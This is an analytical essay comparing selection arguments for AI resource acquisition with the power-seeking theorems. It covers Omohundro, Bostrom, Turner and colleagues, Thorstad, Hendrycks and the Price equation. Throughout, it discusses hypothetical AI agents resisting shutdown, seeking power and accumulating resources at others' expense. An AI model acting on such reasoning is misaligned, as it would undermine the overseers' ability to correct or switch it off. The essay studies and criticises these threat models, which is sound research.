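# Do selection arguments for AI resource acquisition escape the objections to the power-seeking theorems?

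## Two arguments that AI systems will acquire resources

Many researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) expect advanced AI systems to gain resources and power. Resources in this debate are computing hardware, money, energy and raw materials. Power is, roughly, the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, and it includes the ability to keep running when someone wants to switch the system off. The researchers worry because humans need the same resources, and because a system that had gathered enough of them would be hard to correct.

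There are two arguments that AI systems will acquire resources even if nobody designs them to. The first is instrumental convergence: money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal, so an agent with almost any goal has a reason to get them. The second is selection. If some AI systems gain more resources than their rivals, and those resources go into running more systems of the same kind, then systems that acquire resources will become common, whether or not any of them reasons about power.

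Since 2019, several researchers have proved the power-seeking theorems, which state instrumental convergence in exact mathematical terms. Critics have raised three objections to these theorems, but selection arguments do not appear to use the disputed premises.

### Instrumental convergence

In an early and influential paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The stock example is a chess robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) gives it the single goal of winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could spend money on chess books and tutors, so it will form the subgoals of getting more of both. It will also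 resist being unplugged, because it can't play chess once it is shut down. Breaking into computers and robbing banks would help it win, and because its goal concerns only chess, it has no reason not to do these things.

Bostrom (2012) turned the idea into a general thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. Bostrom argues that some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These include self-preservation, the preservation of the agent's present goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Bostrom was wary of the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People do not normally have a drive to fill in their tax returns, even though doing so averts trouble that would interfere with most of their goals.

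On this view, even an agent with a modest goal can have reason to acquire many resources. An agent built to make exactly 32 paperclips could use spare resources to check the count, and then to check that check. Each check would be worth less than the last, but Bostrom argues that the agent would continue as long as it had no better use for its resources. Where resources are hard to get or hard to turn into anything useful, the reason to gather them weakens or disappears. Bostrom adds that the same may hold for an agent competing with others of similar power, since the others may have taken everything first. This qualification matters for the comparison with selection, because Bostrom's clearest case is a superintelligence without serious rivals, while selection requires several systems that fare unequally well.

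Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, offers a rough test of what counts as "a wide range of final goals". It considers all the computer programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long that could serve as workable scoring rules for outcomes. A strategy is convergent if the best available plan for at least 90 per cent of them involves it. The 90 per cent threshold is arbitrary, as the entry admits, and the decision to count programs is arguably arbitrary too. The entry also treats convergence as a property of the space of possible agents and expressly denies that it is a forecast about any particular laboratory. Someone who treasures a certain oak tree, for example, will not cut it down for timber, no matter how many other preferences that person might have had would favour doing so.

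*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) distinguishes two claims that Bostrom's thesis conflates. "Goal realization" is the claim that power would help agents achieve their goals, and "goal pursuit" is the claim that agents are likely to seek power. Getting from the first claim to the second requires further premises about what else an agent values. Thorstad, for example, has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Assuming that goals are random does not help much either. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow) used decision theory to examine that assumption and found some biases, including one towards choices that leave less to chance and one towards keeping one's present desires. On Thorstad's reading, however, these results do not establish a troubling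 kind of power-seeking without more substantive assumptions about the agents.

### One small world for both arguments

A toy case introduces the vocabulary of both arguments. It simplifies an environment that *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses to illustrate its theorems.

A program starts in a hallway, where it can shut itself down, go left or go right. The left room has one place to stop. The right room has two, and the program can move between them. It can't return to the hallway from either room, and shutdown is permanent. The hallway, shutdown and the three stopping places are the *states* of this environment, and the available moves are the *actions*.

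A *reward function* gives each state a number and represents a goal. Suppose it gives 3 to the place on the left, 2 and 1 to the places on the right, and 0 to shutdown. The hallway's reward hardly matters because the program passes through it only once. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an *optimal policy* is one that collects as much reward as possible. If the program runs for a very long time, nearly all its reward comes from the place where it ends up, so the optimal policy is to go left and stay there. Swapping the 3 and the 2 makes going right optimal.

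There are 24 ways to distribute these four numbers over the four final states. Twelve of them put the 3 in the right-hand room, six put it on the left and six put it on shutdown. So going right, which keeps the most options open, is optimal for half of the possible reward functions, and shutting down is optimal for a quarter. The power-seeking theorems establish much more general results of this kind.

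Now set aside the reward function and suppose the hallway contains a hundred programs, 90 that always go left and 10 that always go right. These are two *variants*, types of system that differ in some heritable behaviour. Each program that goes left earns enough from the work there to pay for two programs in the next round, and each that goes right earns enough to pay for three. Every new program behaves like the one that paid for it, which is *heredity*. A variant's *fitness* is the rate at which its copies grow in number, here two for the left-goers and three for the right-goers. After five rounds the left-goers still lead by 2,880 to 2,430, but after six they trail by 5,760 to 7,290. After twelve, the right-goers make up over 93 per cent of the population.

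Each ingredient is necessary. If every new program tossed a coin to choose its room, the population would stay split about evenly, however much better programs did in the right-hand room. If all hundred programs had gone left at the start, and copying were perfect, no program would ever go right. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, takes these conditions (variation, retention and differences in fitness) from the biologist Richard Lewontin and argues that AI development will meet them. Retention doesn't require genes, only that each generation resembles the last, and a company achieves this when it adjusts last year's model or imitates a rival's.

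In the example, pursuing a reward well and spreading through the population are separate things. With the 3 in the left-hand room, an agent that pursues its reward perfectly goes left every time, and in twelve rounds its kind shrinks from nine tenths of the population to less than a tenth. An agent that goes right may be a crude script with no goal at all. Hendrycks makes the same point with the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will swallow both. The fluke intends no harm, and its behaviour spreads because it works. Selection can also produce agents that value the means themselves. Arbital gives the example of human curiosity, which evolved as a separate motive, so that people do not value information only for what it will get them. An *acquisitive variant*, one whose behaviour gains it more resources than its rivals gain, might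 therefore acquire resources as a means to something else, for the sake of acquiring, or out of habit.

In the example, the room with more options also supports more programs, but this is a stipulation and doesn't follow from the layout of the hallway. If the left-hand room had supported three programs and the right-hand room two, the same arithmetic would have favoured the variant with fewer options.

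### Three objections to the theorems

In the *measure objection*, critics ask why goals should have the weights that the theorems give them. The count of 24 treats every arrangement of the numbers as equally important. Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that "most" rests on a plain count, and that some arrangements may be more likely in practice than others.

The *optimality objection* is that real systems are not optimal and may not pursue their reward at all. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope go further in AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They doubt that a trained network contains anything like a separate goal. They think it learns a collection of habits, each triggered by some context, which people describe as a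 goal when that description happens to fit.

The *counting objection* is that the number of possible goals of a certain kind does not show how likely a real process is to produce one. Belrose and Pope point out that networks that fit their training examples but fail on everything else vastly outnumber those that also handle new cases, yet training regularly finds networks that handle new cases.

The measure objection and the counting objection are easy to confuse because both are objections to the step from "most" to "probably". If everyone agreed that the 24 arrangements deserve equal weight as possible goals, that would settle the measure objection for this example. But a firm that trained all its programs on the same arrangement would still get the same behaviour each time, so the list of possible goals would not predict what the firm produces. Answering the counting objection requires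 facts about the process that makes the systems. If those facts also fixed the weights, they would answer both objections.

### Why selection looks like a way out

In the May 2026 Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry finds it strange that debates about AI risk rely so heavily on instrumental convergence and so little on evolution. He argues that natural selection is "a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures" and that it works in machines as well as in living things. He thinks the older argument from instrumental convergence depends on "contested assumptions" about how a system's intelligence is tied to its goals.

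The hallway example shows the appeal of selection arguments. The right-goers took over without being optimal; they only had to do better than the left-goers. The population shares came from a head count and two growth rates, so nobody had to assign weights to possible goals. The prediction came from a process that ran round after round, whereas the theorems rest on a count of arrangements. Selection also acts directly on what systems do, regardless of what would have been useful to them, so in Thorstad's terms it goes straight to goal pursuit.

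Omohundro had already used selection in the older argument, though for a different purpose. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, Omohundro (2009) argued that an agent with inconsistent preferences loses resources to competitors who notice, so markets and biological evolution both push agents towards rationality. But they correct only the mistakes that some competitor is currently exploiting, and Omohundro relied on machines that inspect and improve themselves to correct the rest. Selection used this way has to produce an agent close to ideally rational, which then wants resources. A selection argument proper seems much less demanding, because it needs selection to produce only the acquisitive behaviour.

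Boudry, however, argues that whether AI systems turn out selfish depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. *Evolvable AI* (2026), by the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, draws a similar line between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control copying, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment where no one has that control. The hallway example makes similar unstated assumptions: someone put ten right-goers in it at the start, copying never produced a third variant, and the example stipulates that the right-hand room gives a larger reward.

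The objections could return through those stipulations. A choice of starting population may need as much defence as a choice of weights over goals. If new variants arise through retraining or redesign, a claim that most possible changes lead towards acquisitiveness would be another counting argument. And if people do the selecting, the systems that grow fastest may be the obedient or thrifty ones. So the question is whether differential growth removes the measure, optimality and counting objections or moves them into assumptions about which variants exist, how new ones arise and what does the selecting.

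## What the power-seeking theorems prove

In the hallway example, going right was optimal for half the arrangements of one set of four numbers. Turner and colleagues prove results of this kind for every set of numbers and every environment with a certain kind of symmetry. They do this by swapping the rewards of different states. The method is simple, but stating the results exactly takes some definitions.

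The environments are *Markov decision processes*, each with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and the agent's action. Turner and colleagues leave out the reward function so that they can vary it while everything else stays fixed. A *discount rate* γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts when it comes later. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 per cent of its value, and one two steps away for 81 per cent. At γ = 1, only the long-run average reward matters.

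### POWER as average optimal value

The paper's hallway is slightly more complex than the simplified one. In the left room, the program can stay in L1 but must leave L2 immediately. In the right room, it can stay in either R1 or R2. Shutdown is still permanent.

In this theory, an option is a *visit distribution*, which lists how often an agent following a given policy from a given starting state will be in each state, with later visits discounted. At γ = 0.9, an agent that stays in L1 forever makes 10 discounted visits there (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), while one that starts in L1 and alternates between L1 and L2 makes about 5.3 visits to L1 and 4.7 to L2. An agent that has shut down has one option, an agent in L1 has only the two just described, and an agent in R1 has three, since it can stay, move to R2 and stay there, or alternate between the two states.

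An option's value for a given reward function is the sum, over all states, of the visits to each state multiplied by that state's reward. The largest such sum is the *optimal value* of the starting state, which measures how well an agent could do from there. The proofs can ignore some options, such as alternating between R1 and R2, which is never strictly better than staying in whichever of them has the higher reward. In the left room, however, alternating can be the best choice, because it is the only way to keep collecting rewards from L2.

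Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, so their measure averages optimal value over many reward functions. They call it POWER, in capitals. For a given distribution of reward functions, the POWER of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V(R, s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here R is a reward function drawn from the distribution, V is the optimal value of s under R, and E takes the average over draws. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it cannot control. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. One action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much POWER.

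Suppose that each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down gets the shutdown state's reward, which is 1/2 on average, so the POWER of shutdown is 1/2. An agent in R1 can settle in the better of two states, and the larger of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average, so the POWER of R1 is 2/3. The POWER of L1 falls in between, at (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9. It is lower than R1's because, when L2 has a higher reward than L1, the agent can collect that higher reward only on every other step.

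### The vote among permuted goals

These values depend on the distribution over reward functions. If all the weight is on one that rewards only shutdown, then shutdown has as much POWER as any state can have. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each distribution with its permutations, to get a result that doesn't depend on choosing one distribution. A permutation shuffles which states get which rewards, and a distribution's orbit is the set of all distributions that this shuffling can produce. The results also cover individual goals, because a single reward function is a distribution with all its weight on one goal.

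One permutation swaps L1 with R1 and L2 with R2. If a reward function gives 1 in L1 and L2 and 0 elsewhere, an agent in L1 can collect 1 at every step, and an agent in R1 can collect nothing. Swapping the rewards reverses this. The same is true of any reward function that makes L1 better than R1, because R1's options include a copy of L1's. After the swap, R1 is worth at least what L1 was worth before, and L1 is worth at most what R1 was worth before.

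So every member of the orbit that favours L1 has a partner that favours R1. No two members share a partner, because swapping twice restores the original, so at least as many members favour R1 as favour L1. Turner and colleagues say an inequality holds for "most" distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly satisfy it as strictly satisfy its reverse.

This "most" is weaker than the everyday word, since a tie is enough. Where the larger set of options contains something beyond the copy, as R1's does, it is provably false that the reverse inequality holds for most distributions, so R1 wins outright in at least one orbit. It need not win in all of them, because a reward function that gives the same reward everywhere is alone in its orbit and favours neither place.

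The orbit of the uniform distribution also contains only that distribution, because permuting independent and identically distributed draws leaves their joint distribution unchanged. For anyone who believes that rewards are distributed this way, the majority count over the orbit becomes an ordinary comparison of averages or probabilities.

The results also hold only for pairs of states, a limit stated in a footnote to the paper. In the simplified hallway, with one stopping place on the left, a patient agent values each room at the highest number in it. Shutdown is worth less than the left room in 12 of the 24 arrangements, and the left room is worth less than the right room in 16, but both are true in only six. A ranking of three states can therefore be wrong for three quarters of the orbit even when each pairwise comparison holds for at least half of it.

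### Death, a cherry and an apple

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a small example from the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and be killed immediately by a ghost, or go right and get a cherry or an apple, whichever the player prefers. A utility function assigns 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in some order, and the player picks the outcome with the highest number.

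| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

Two of the six permutations favour death and four favour survival. The swapping argument explains the ratio. In the first row, exchanging the ghost's number with the cherry's gives 5, 10, 0, and exchanging it with the apple's gives 0, 5, 10. The same two swaps in the second row give the other two survival rows. So each utility function that favours death has two partners that favour survival, and no partner appears twice.

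More arrangements favour survival because it leads to two outcomes and death leads to one. The particular numbers make little difference. With 10, 0 and 0, for example, there are only three distinct arrangements, and two favour survival while one favours death.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that having more such swaps guarantees a stronger tendency, a question Turner and colleagues had left open. If every setting that favours the smaller set has n distinct partners that favour the larger one, then in each orbit at least n times as many members favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. The theorem also extends beyond optimal agents to retargetable decision processes, whose choice moves from one set of outcomes to another when their parameters are permuted.

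### Keeping options open and avoiding shutdown

In the abstract of their published paper, Turner and colleagues say they prove that certain symmetries are sufficient for optimal policies to tend to seek power. Because the symmetries are a sufficient condition, the theorems don't settle whether the tendency exists where they are missing.

The simplest result is that if one state's options include a copy of another's, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most distributions, at every discount rate. Suppose an agent in a hallway can go through a left or right door, and its options after going right include a copy of its options after going left. If it can't return to the hallway after going left, going right tends to seek more POWER. If it can reach the regions beyond the doors only through those doors, going right also tends to be optimal. Both statements hold at every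 discount rate.

The remaining results describe where agents that maximise their average reward end up. In the long run, such an agent settles into a pattern, such as staying in one state or going round a loop. If one set of patterns contains a copy of another, and no other pattern worth choosing shares a state with either set, then these agents tend to end up in the larger set. For example, an agent that can move freely among three similar rooms will, for most reward functions, end up somewhere in the second and third rooms rather than in the first.

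It follows that these agents tend not to end up in any particular state where they could stay for ever, provided there is at least one other such state. In the simplified hallway, shutdown was optimal for only a quarter of the arrangements. If there were a thousand stopping places with a thousand different rewards, any given one would be optimal in only one arrangement in a thousand. Agents may still pass through such a state, as a robot may cross the middle of a room without stopping there. But an agent that enters shutdown cannot leave, so a policy that ends up elsewhere must avoid shutdown altogether. The claim that optimal agents tend to resist being switched off rests on this theorem.

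The definition of POWER doesn't guarantee that optimal policies seek it, however. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one move leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, but the second move is optimal with probability 2/3. Every end state worth choosing after the second move can also be reached after the first, but by a longer route. POWER is an average, so one extra option can raise it even if that option is useless for most goals.

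### Where the theorems apply

Turner and colleagues restrict their theorems to optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, and they note that most real tasks are only partly observable. After the paper was accepted, they revised it to point out that optimal policies can differ in kind from the policies that real systems learn. In a May 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post about the same theory, Turner wrote that the post's narrow technical claims were correct but rejected its picture of how reward works in training.

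The symmetry conditions are demanding too. Turner and his coauthors describe the conditions for the results that hold at every discount rate as hard to satisfy, and consider the long-run results more widely applicable. In forum exchanges with Turner, one critic argued that even the long-run results don't apply to many ordinary environments. Several of the critic's cases can be checked against the paper's current text.

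One of them is a car on a one-way street. Suppose there are five places to stop, the last of which amounts to shutdown. At each place the car can wait or move on, but it can't go back. Waiting at the first place keeps all five available, which preserves the most POWER. But if each place has a different reward, the best one lies further on in four fifths of the possible orderings, and the optimal policy is then to drive on and give up POWER.

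Turner replied that most optimal policies still end up somewhere other than the last place, which is all that the theorem about end states claims. The example breaks a different condition. A theorem about which action to take requires that the two actions lead to end states that don't overlap, but the car can wait and still reach everything it could reach by driving on. Turner agreed that the paper needed to state this requirement. The current version does, and illustrates it with a fork in the road whose branches lead to separate sets of outcomes.

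The critic also objected that the theorems do not apply in states where the agent can take a reversible action, but this is too strong for the current version. The theorem about end states has no such requirement, and the theorem about actions can apply when the agent can undo the option-preserving move, as long as it can't undo the other one. But the theory is of little use when both moves are reversible. Turner and colleagues prove that if each of two states can be reached from the other in one step with certainty, their difference in POWER shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, so a patient agent loses almost no POWER by moving between them.

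Loops of unequal length also cause trouble, and this objection holds, because a copy must match exactly. An agent going round a loop of three states spends a third of its time in each, and relabelling the states cannot turn that into staying in one place. If the smaller region has such a loop and the larger region has none, the larger region contains no copy of the smaller, however many other options it offers.

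Randomness is the most serious of these problems. Turner and colleagues use Pac-Man to illustrate shutdown avoidance, and the critic asked what would happen if one ghost moved at random. Dying now would lead to one definite end state, while surviving could lead to many, because the state includes the ghosts' final positions. No policy could guarantee a particular one of these end states. The options after surviving would then contain no copy of the single option after dying, so the theorem would not apply. Surviving might still be optimal for most reward functions, but that would need a separate proof.

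The critic concluded that the theorems generally fail in random environments. Formally, the theorems allow for chance. For example, they would cover a building whose right wing contained two exact replicas of the left wing, with the same random events in each. But few real environments contain exact replicas, so in practice the critic is largely right. The current version of the paper concedes that irregular randomness can make the similarity condition hard to meet, and it leaves "almost similar" sets of outcomes to future work.

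A dispute about a vase ended less clearly. An earlier version of the text suggested that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking a vase, since an intact vase leaves more options. The critic objected that every goal that favours an intact vase has a mirror-image goal that favours a broken one. Turner replied that the claim was about breaking the vase immediately, and that an agent might well break it later. The current version includes the word "immediately".

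### From keeping options to taking over

Thorstad asks what these results contribute to the argument that AI could disempower humanity. That argument needs what Thorstad calls "catastrophic goal pursuit", the claim that a wide range of agents would probably seek power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. The weaker claims of "goal realization" (power helps with many goals) and "goal pursuit" (many agents are likely to seek power) are not enough, because agents can seek some power without seeking nearly that much. Most people want to be paid every month, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world, and not only because they expect to fail.

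The theorems make the first claim precise, since a state with high POWER is by definition one from which an agent can do well on average across goals. The results about optimal actions partly support the second claim, but only for agents that act optimally and whose goals are spread roughly evenly over an orbit. The theorems don't establish the third claim. An optimal policy takes the better option however small the advantage, so the number of goals that favour an action doesn't show how much the agent gains by taking it. On the uniform distribution, a patient agent with a free choice among n stopping places has POWER n/(n + 1). Going from one place to two adds 1/6, while going from 100 to 101 adds about 0.0001.

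Thorstad accuses Turner and colleagues of "premise shifting". He reads their results as best suited to showing that an agent already pursuing a catastrophic goal will resist attempts to switch it off. That would answer people who think such an agent would be easy to stop, but it presupposes that the agent has a catastrophic goal. Showing that an agent seeks POWER, the formal notion of power, doesn't establish that it has such a goal either, because an agent that wants to be in the best position to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales also seeks POWER.

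The charge is fair about the degree of power but less fair about shutdown. The theorem about end states covers agents with harmless goals, such as getting green tea, as well as catastrophic ones. An agent that resists being switched off so it can pursue a harmless goal is already in conflict with the people trying to switch it off. Getting from that conflict to the disempowerment of humanity still takes further premises about how far the agent would go and what else it cares about.

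Resource acquisition could connect POWER-seeking to disempowering others, but Turner and colleagues only conjecture this. They extrapolate from their results that, when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They also admit that they have no formal account yet of whether an agent that seeks POWER usually takes power away from other agents, or of what would make it do so. They cite earlier work in which agents behaved as adversaries to a human player, but those agents were built with the objective of minimising the player's influence.

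Thorstad notes that the conjecture comes without extended argument and considers one that might support it: an agent that wants to keep its options open might need all the resources it can get, both to widen its choices and to stop humans from narrowing them. Thorstad replies, drawing on Gallow, that disempowering humans could also remove options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. And an agent may value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe.

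A rich agent can plausibly do everything a poor one can and more, so wealth should tend to bring POWER. But a rich agent can also spend its money and become poor, so the outcomes open to the two overlap, and the theorems don't show that getting rich first is optimal. For many goals it could be a detour. Even if getting rich first were optimal, it would harm others only if the agent's gains came at their expense, and the theorems include no premise about that.

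## What a selection argument assumes and derives

The power-seeking theorems describe a single agent, while selection arguments start with many AI systems that draw on the same hardware, money and customers. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on natural selection and advanced AI, treats them as a separate family from Omohundro's argument about what a rational agent would do. With every step written out, a selection argument has five premises:

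1. The AI systems in a population differ in how many resources their behaviour gains them.
2. Their copies and successors inherit the difference.
3. Gaining more resources makes a variant grow faster.
4. The advantage is large enough, and lasts for enough generations, to change the make-up of the population.
5. Nothing stops or reverses the process.

Therefore, acquisitive variants will come to make up most of the population.

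This conclusion concerns shares of a population and implies nothing about what any one system wants. In the hallway, no program ever changed its behaviour, and the right-goers took over only because they produced more successors. If the left-goers halved in every round and the right-goers fell by a tenth, the right-goers' share would still approach 100% as the whole population died out. The result also depends on whether one counts copies or the computing power they control, since a variant that runs as a few very large systems could hold most of the computing power while making up a tiny fraction of the copies.

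The first three premises adapt the conditions for natural selection that Lewontin (1970) set out for living things in *The Units of Selection*. Hendrycks's inheritance condition is looser than Lewontin's, because it requires that later versions resemble earlier ones, while Lewontin's requires that offspring resemble their parents in how well they reproduce. For example, a trading program could pass on its methods perfectly and still lose its edge once its rivals had adopted them. Neither condition specifies which trait will spread. Premise 3 adds the claim that resource acquisition is the trait that goes with growth.

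### The replicator equation

The *replicator equation* gives the change in each variant's share when copying is perfect. For a population that reproduces in rounds, it is

x_i(t + 1) = x_i(t) × f_i / f̄(t)

Here x_i(t) is the share of variant i in round t, and f_i is its fitness, the number of copies each member leaves. The average fitness, f̄(t), weights each variant's fitness by its share. A variant gains share when its fitness is above the average and loses share when it is below. In the hallway's first round the average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1, so the right-goers' share rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × 3/2.1, or about 0.14. For growth without separate rounds, the equation becomes dx_i/dt = x_i(f_i − f̄), where dx_i/dt is how fast the share changes and f_i is now a growth rate.

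If the fitnesses stay constant, the ratio between two variants' shares changes by the same factor, f_1/f_2, in every round. The fitter variant therefore eventually outnumbers the other, however small its fitness advantage, as long as it is present at the start. This can take many rounds. If the right-goers begin as one program in a thousand, they are in the majority after 18 rounds when they make three copies for every two their rivals make, but only after 142 rounds when their advantage is 5 per cent.

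How long that is in years depends on what counts as a generation. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, count one cycle of training and deployment, which they put at three months to a year. On that scale, 18 rounds last between four and a half and 18 years, and 142 rounds last at least 35 years. In a companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), they prove that selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best-adapted type starts out rare enough. Hendrycks imagines several generations passing within minutes. Software can change that fast, but a generation counts towards premise 4 only if hardware, money or users move from the slower growers to the faster ones, and data centres take longer than minutes to change hands.

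Fitness need not stay constant either. Acquisitive systems might do well among thrifty rivals but badly once they are common, if they waste much of what they gain on conflict with each other. The equation still holds, with f_i depending on the shares, but it no longer implies that one variant takes over.

### The Price equation

The replicator equation has no place for copies that differ from their parents. The *Price equation*, which the American scientist George Price published in 1970, does:

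Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The trait, z, can be any quantity, such as the computing power a system gains in a round. Its average over the population is z̄, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next. Each member's relative fitness, w, is its descendants' share of the next generation divided by its own share of this one, so w averages 1. Δz, without the bar, is the difference between a member's trait and the average trait of its copies. E is an average over the parents, weighted by their shares. Cov(w, z) is the covariance, E(wz) − E(w)E(z), which is positive when members with more of the trait tend to leave more descendants.

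A member's descendants make up w times its old share of the population and have the trait value z + Δz, so the new average trait value is E(wz) + E(wΔz). Subtracting the old average, z̄, leaves E(wz) − z̄ + E(wΔz). Because w averages 1, the first two terms equal the covariance of w and z.

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the covariance the *selection* term and the rest the *transmission* term. A population of three variants shows how the two terms interact. Each system gains some units of computing power in a round, and each unit runs one system in the next round.

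| Variant | Share now | Units gained (z) | Relative fitness (w) | Descendants' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifty | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Moderate | 25% | 2 | 1 | 25% |
| Acquisitive | 25% | 4 | 2 | 50% |

With perfect copying, the average gain rises from 2 units to 2.75. The transmission term is zero, so the selection term accounts for the entire increase of 0.75.

Suppose the developers retrain every new system, and half the acquisitive variant's copies come out thrifty. The acquisitive variant's copies now gain 2.5 units on average, 1.5 fewer than their parents. They make up half the new generation, so the transmission term is 0.5 × (−1.5) = −0.75, which cancels the selection term. The population is back at 50, 25 and 25 per cent. The same thing happens in every later round, so the acquisitive variant's share never grows, even though each acquisitive system still leaves four times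 as many descendants as each thrifty one.

Transmission can also produce the change that selection arguments attribute to selection. If all three variants grew equally fast, but retraining turned half the thrifty systems' copies acquisitive, the average would again rise by 0.75 without any selection. A selection argument gives reasons to expect a positive first term, but its conclusion follows only if the second term is small or also positive. Selection arguments usually assume this without defending it.

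Whether the transmission term is small depends partly on what one counts as a member of the population. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, apply the Price equation to a single language model during reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded responses more likely. They count each pair of a prompt and a response as a member, and define its fitness as the factor by which a training step changes its probability. A sycophantic response is sycophantic whichever version of the model produces it, so for traits of this kind the transmission term is zero by construction. If one counts whole systems instead, the same training changes a system into its successor, so its effect belongs to the transmission term.

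The same paper shows why a positive covariance doesn't reveal a cause. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, the reward depended only on a response's quality. A second trait still became more common when it was positively correlated with quality, and rarer when the correlation was negative. Acquisitive AI systems might likewise spread only because the most capable systems happened to be acquisitive. In that case, a developer who separated the two traits could remove the acquisitiveness without reducing growth.

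### Which premises are empirical

Because the Price equation follows from definitions alone, it holds for every population, including one in which acquisitive variants die out. Gardner stresses that it is an identity and cannot be used to predict anything without a more specific model. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, argue that its terms can be interpreted causally only with substantive assumptions about what causes what. Hendrycks writes that the Price equation formally justifies each of Lewontin's conditions. This is true of the conditions' role in defining selection, but it is not evidence that AI systems will meet them.

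Most of the mathematics in a selection argument is in the step from the premises to the conclusion. The premises are claims about the world, though premise 4 also includes some arithmetic.

| Premise | Kind | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Variants differ in what they acquire | Empirical | Whether the starting distribution of goals matters |
| 2. Successors inherit the difference | Empirical | Whether counting possibilities returns through the supply of new variants |
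| 3. Acquisition raises fitness | Empirical | Whether selection favours resource acquisition in the first place |
| 4. Selection is strong and lasts long enough | The size of the advantage is empirical; the time it then needs is mathematical | What training and digital evolution experiments show |
| 5. Nothing stops the process | Empirical | Whether selection favours resource acquisition in the first place |

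None of the five mentions an optimal agent. Premise 3 might still depend on very capable agents, which is the subject of *Whether either argument needs optimal agents*.

### Hendrycks's case for the premises

Hendrycks expects many AI agents rather than one, because users have different needs. People will adapt assistants to themselves, corporations will want agents that make money, and militaries will build their own. Some variation is therefore very likely. Agents differ in acquisitiveness because users set different limits. For example, one firm might tell its agent not to break the law, while a less scrupulous firm tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so Hendrycks expects it to generally do better.

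Hendrycks adds that even a model trained from scratch inherits from earlier ones, because the company reuses successful architectures, datasets and training environments. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, found that models of the same family resemble each other significantly. But this general resemblance doesn't show that models inherit acquisitive behaviour. Resemblance is also not enough by itself, since in the retraining example half of the acquisitive systems' copies matched their parents perfectly and the acquisitive variant still gained nothing.

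Hendrycks's appendix gives a stricter statement, following Godfrey-Smith's *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007). It requires that the trait itself cause some of the covariance with reproduction, and that the population retain its variation "without developmental bias", meaning that copies don't tend to differ from their parents in a particular direction. This rules out the retraining example. However, the main text defends only the looser condition, and AI developers deliberately change their models in particular directions.

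For premise 3, Hendrycks reasons that an agent with more influence and resources will be better at achieving its creator's goals, so more people will adopt it. He also argues that an agent that has become part of a firm's daily operations is harder to switch off, and so more likely to survive. He is more cautious in the appendix, where he says that an agent that hoards power may do worse than one that uses it to create allies. There he replaces "instrumental convergence" with "fitness convergence", the idea that AI systems come to share whatever traits help them spread.

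The paper's title can make premise 3 seem more certain than it is. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish, roughly, when it spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others. It is almost true by definition that selection favours systems that are selfish in this sense. Selection would also favour an assistant that people copy because it serves them generously, and its generosity would then count as selfish. The claim that selection favours systems that gather computing power and money is separate, and it could be false.

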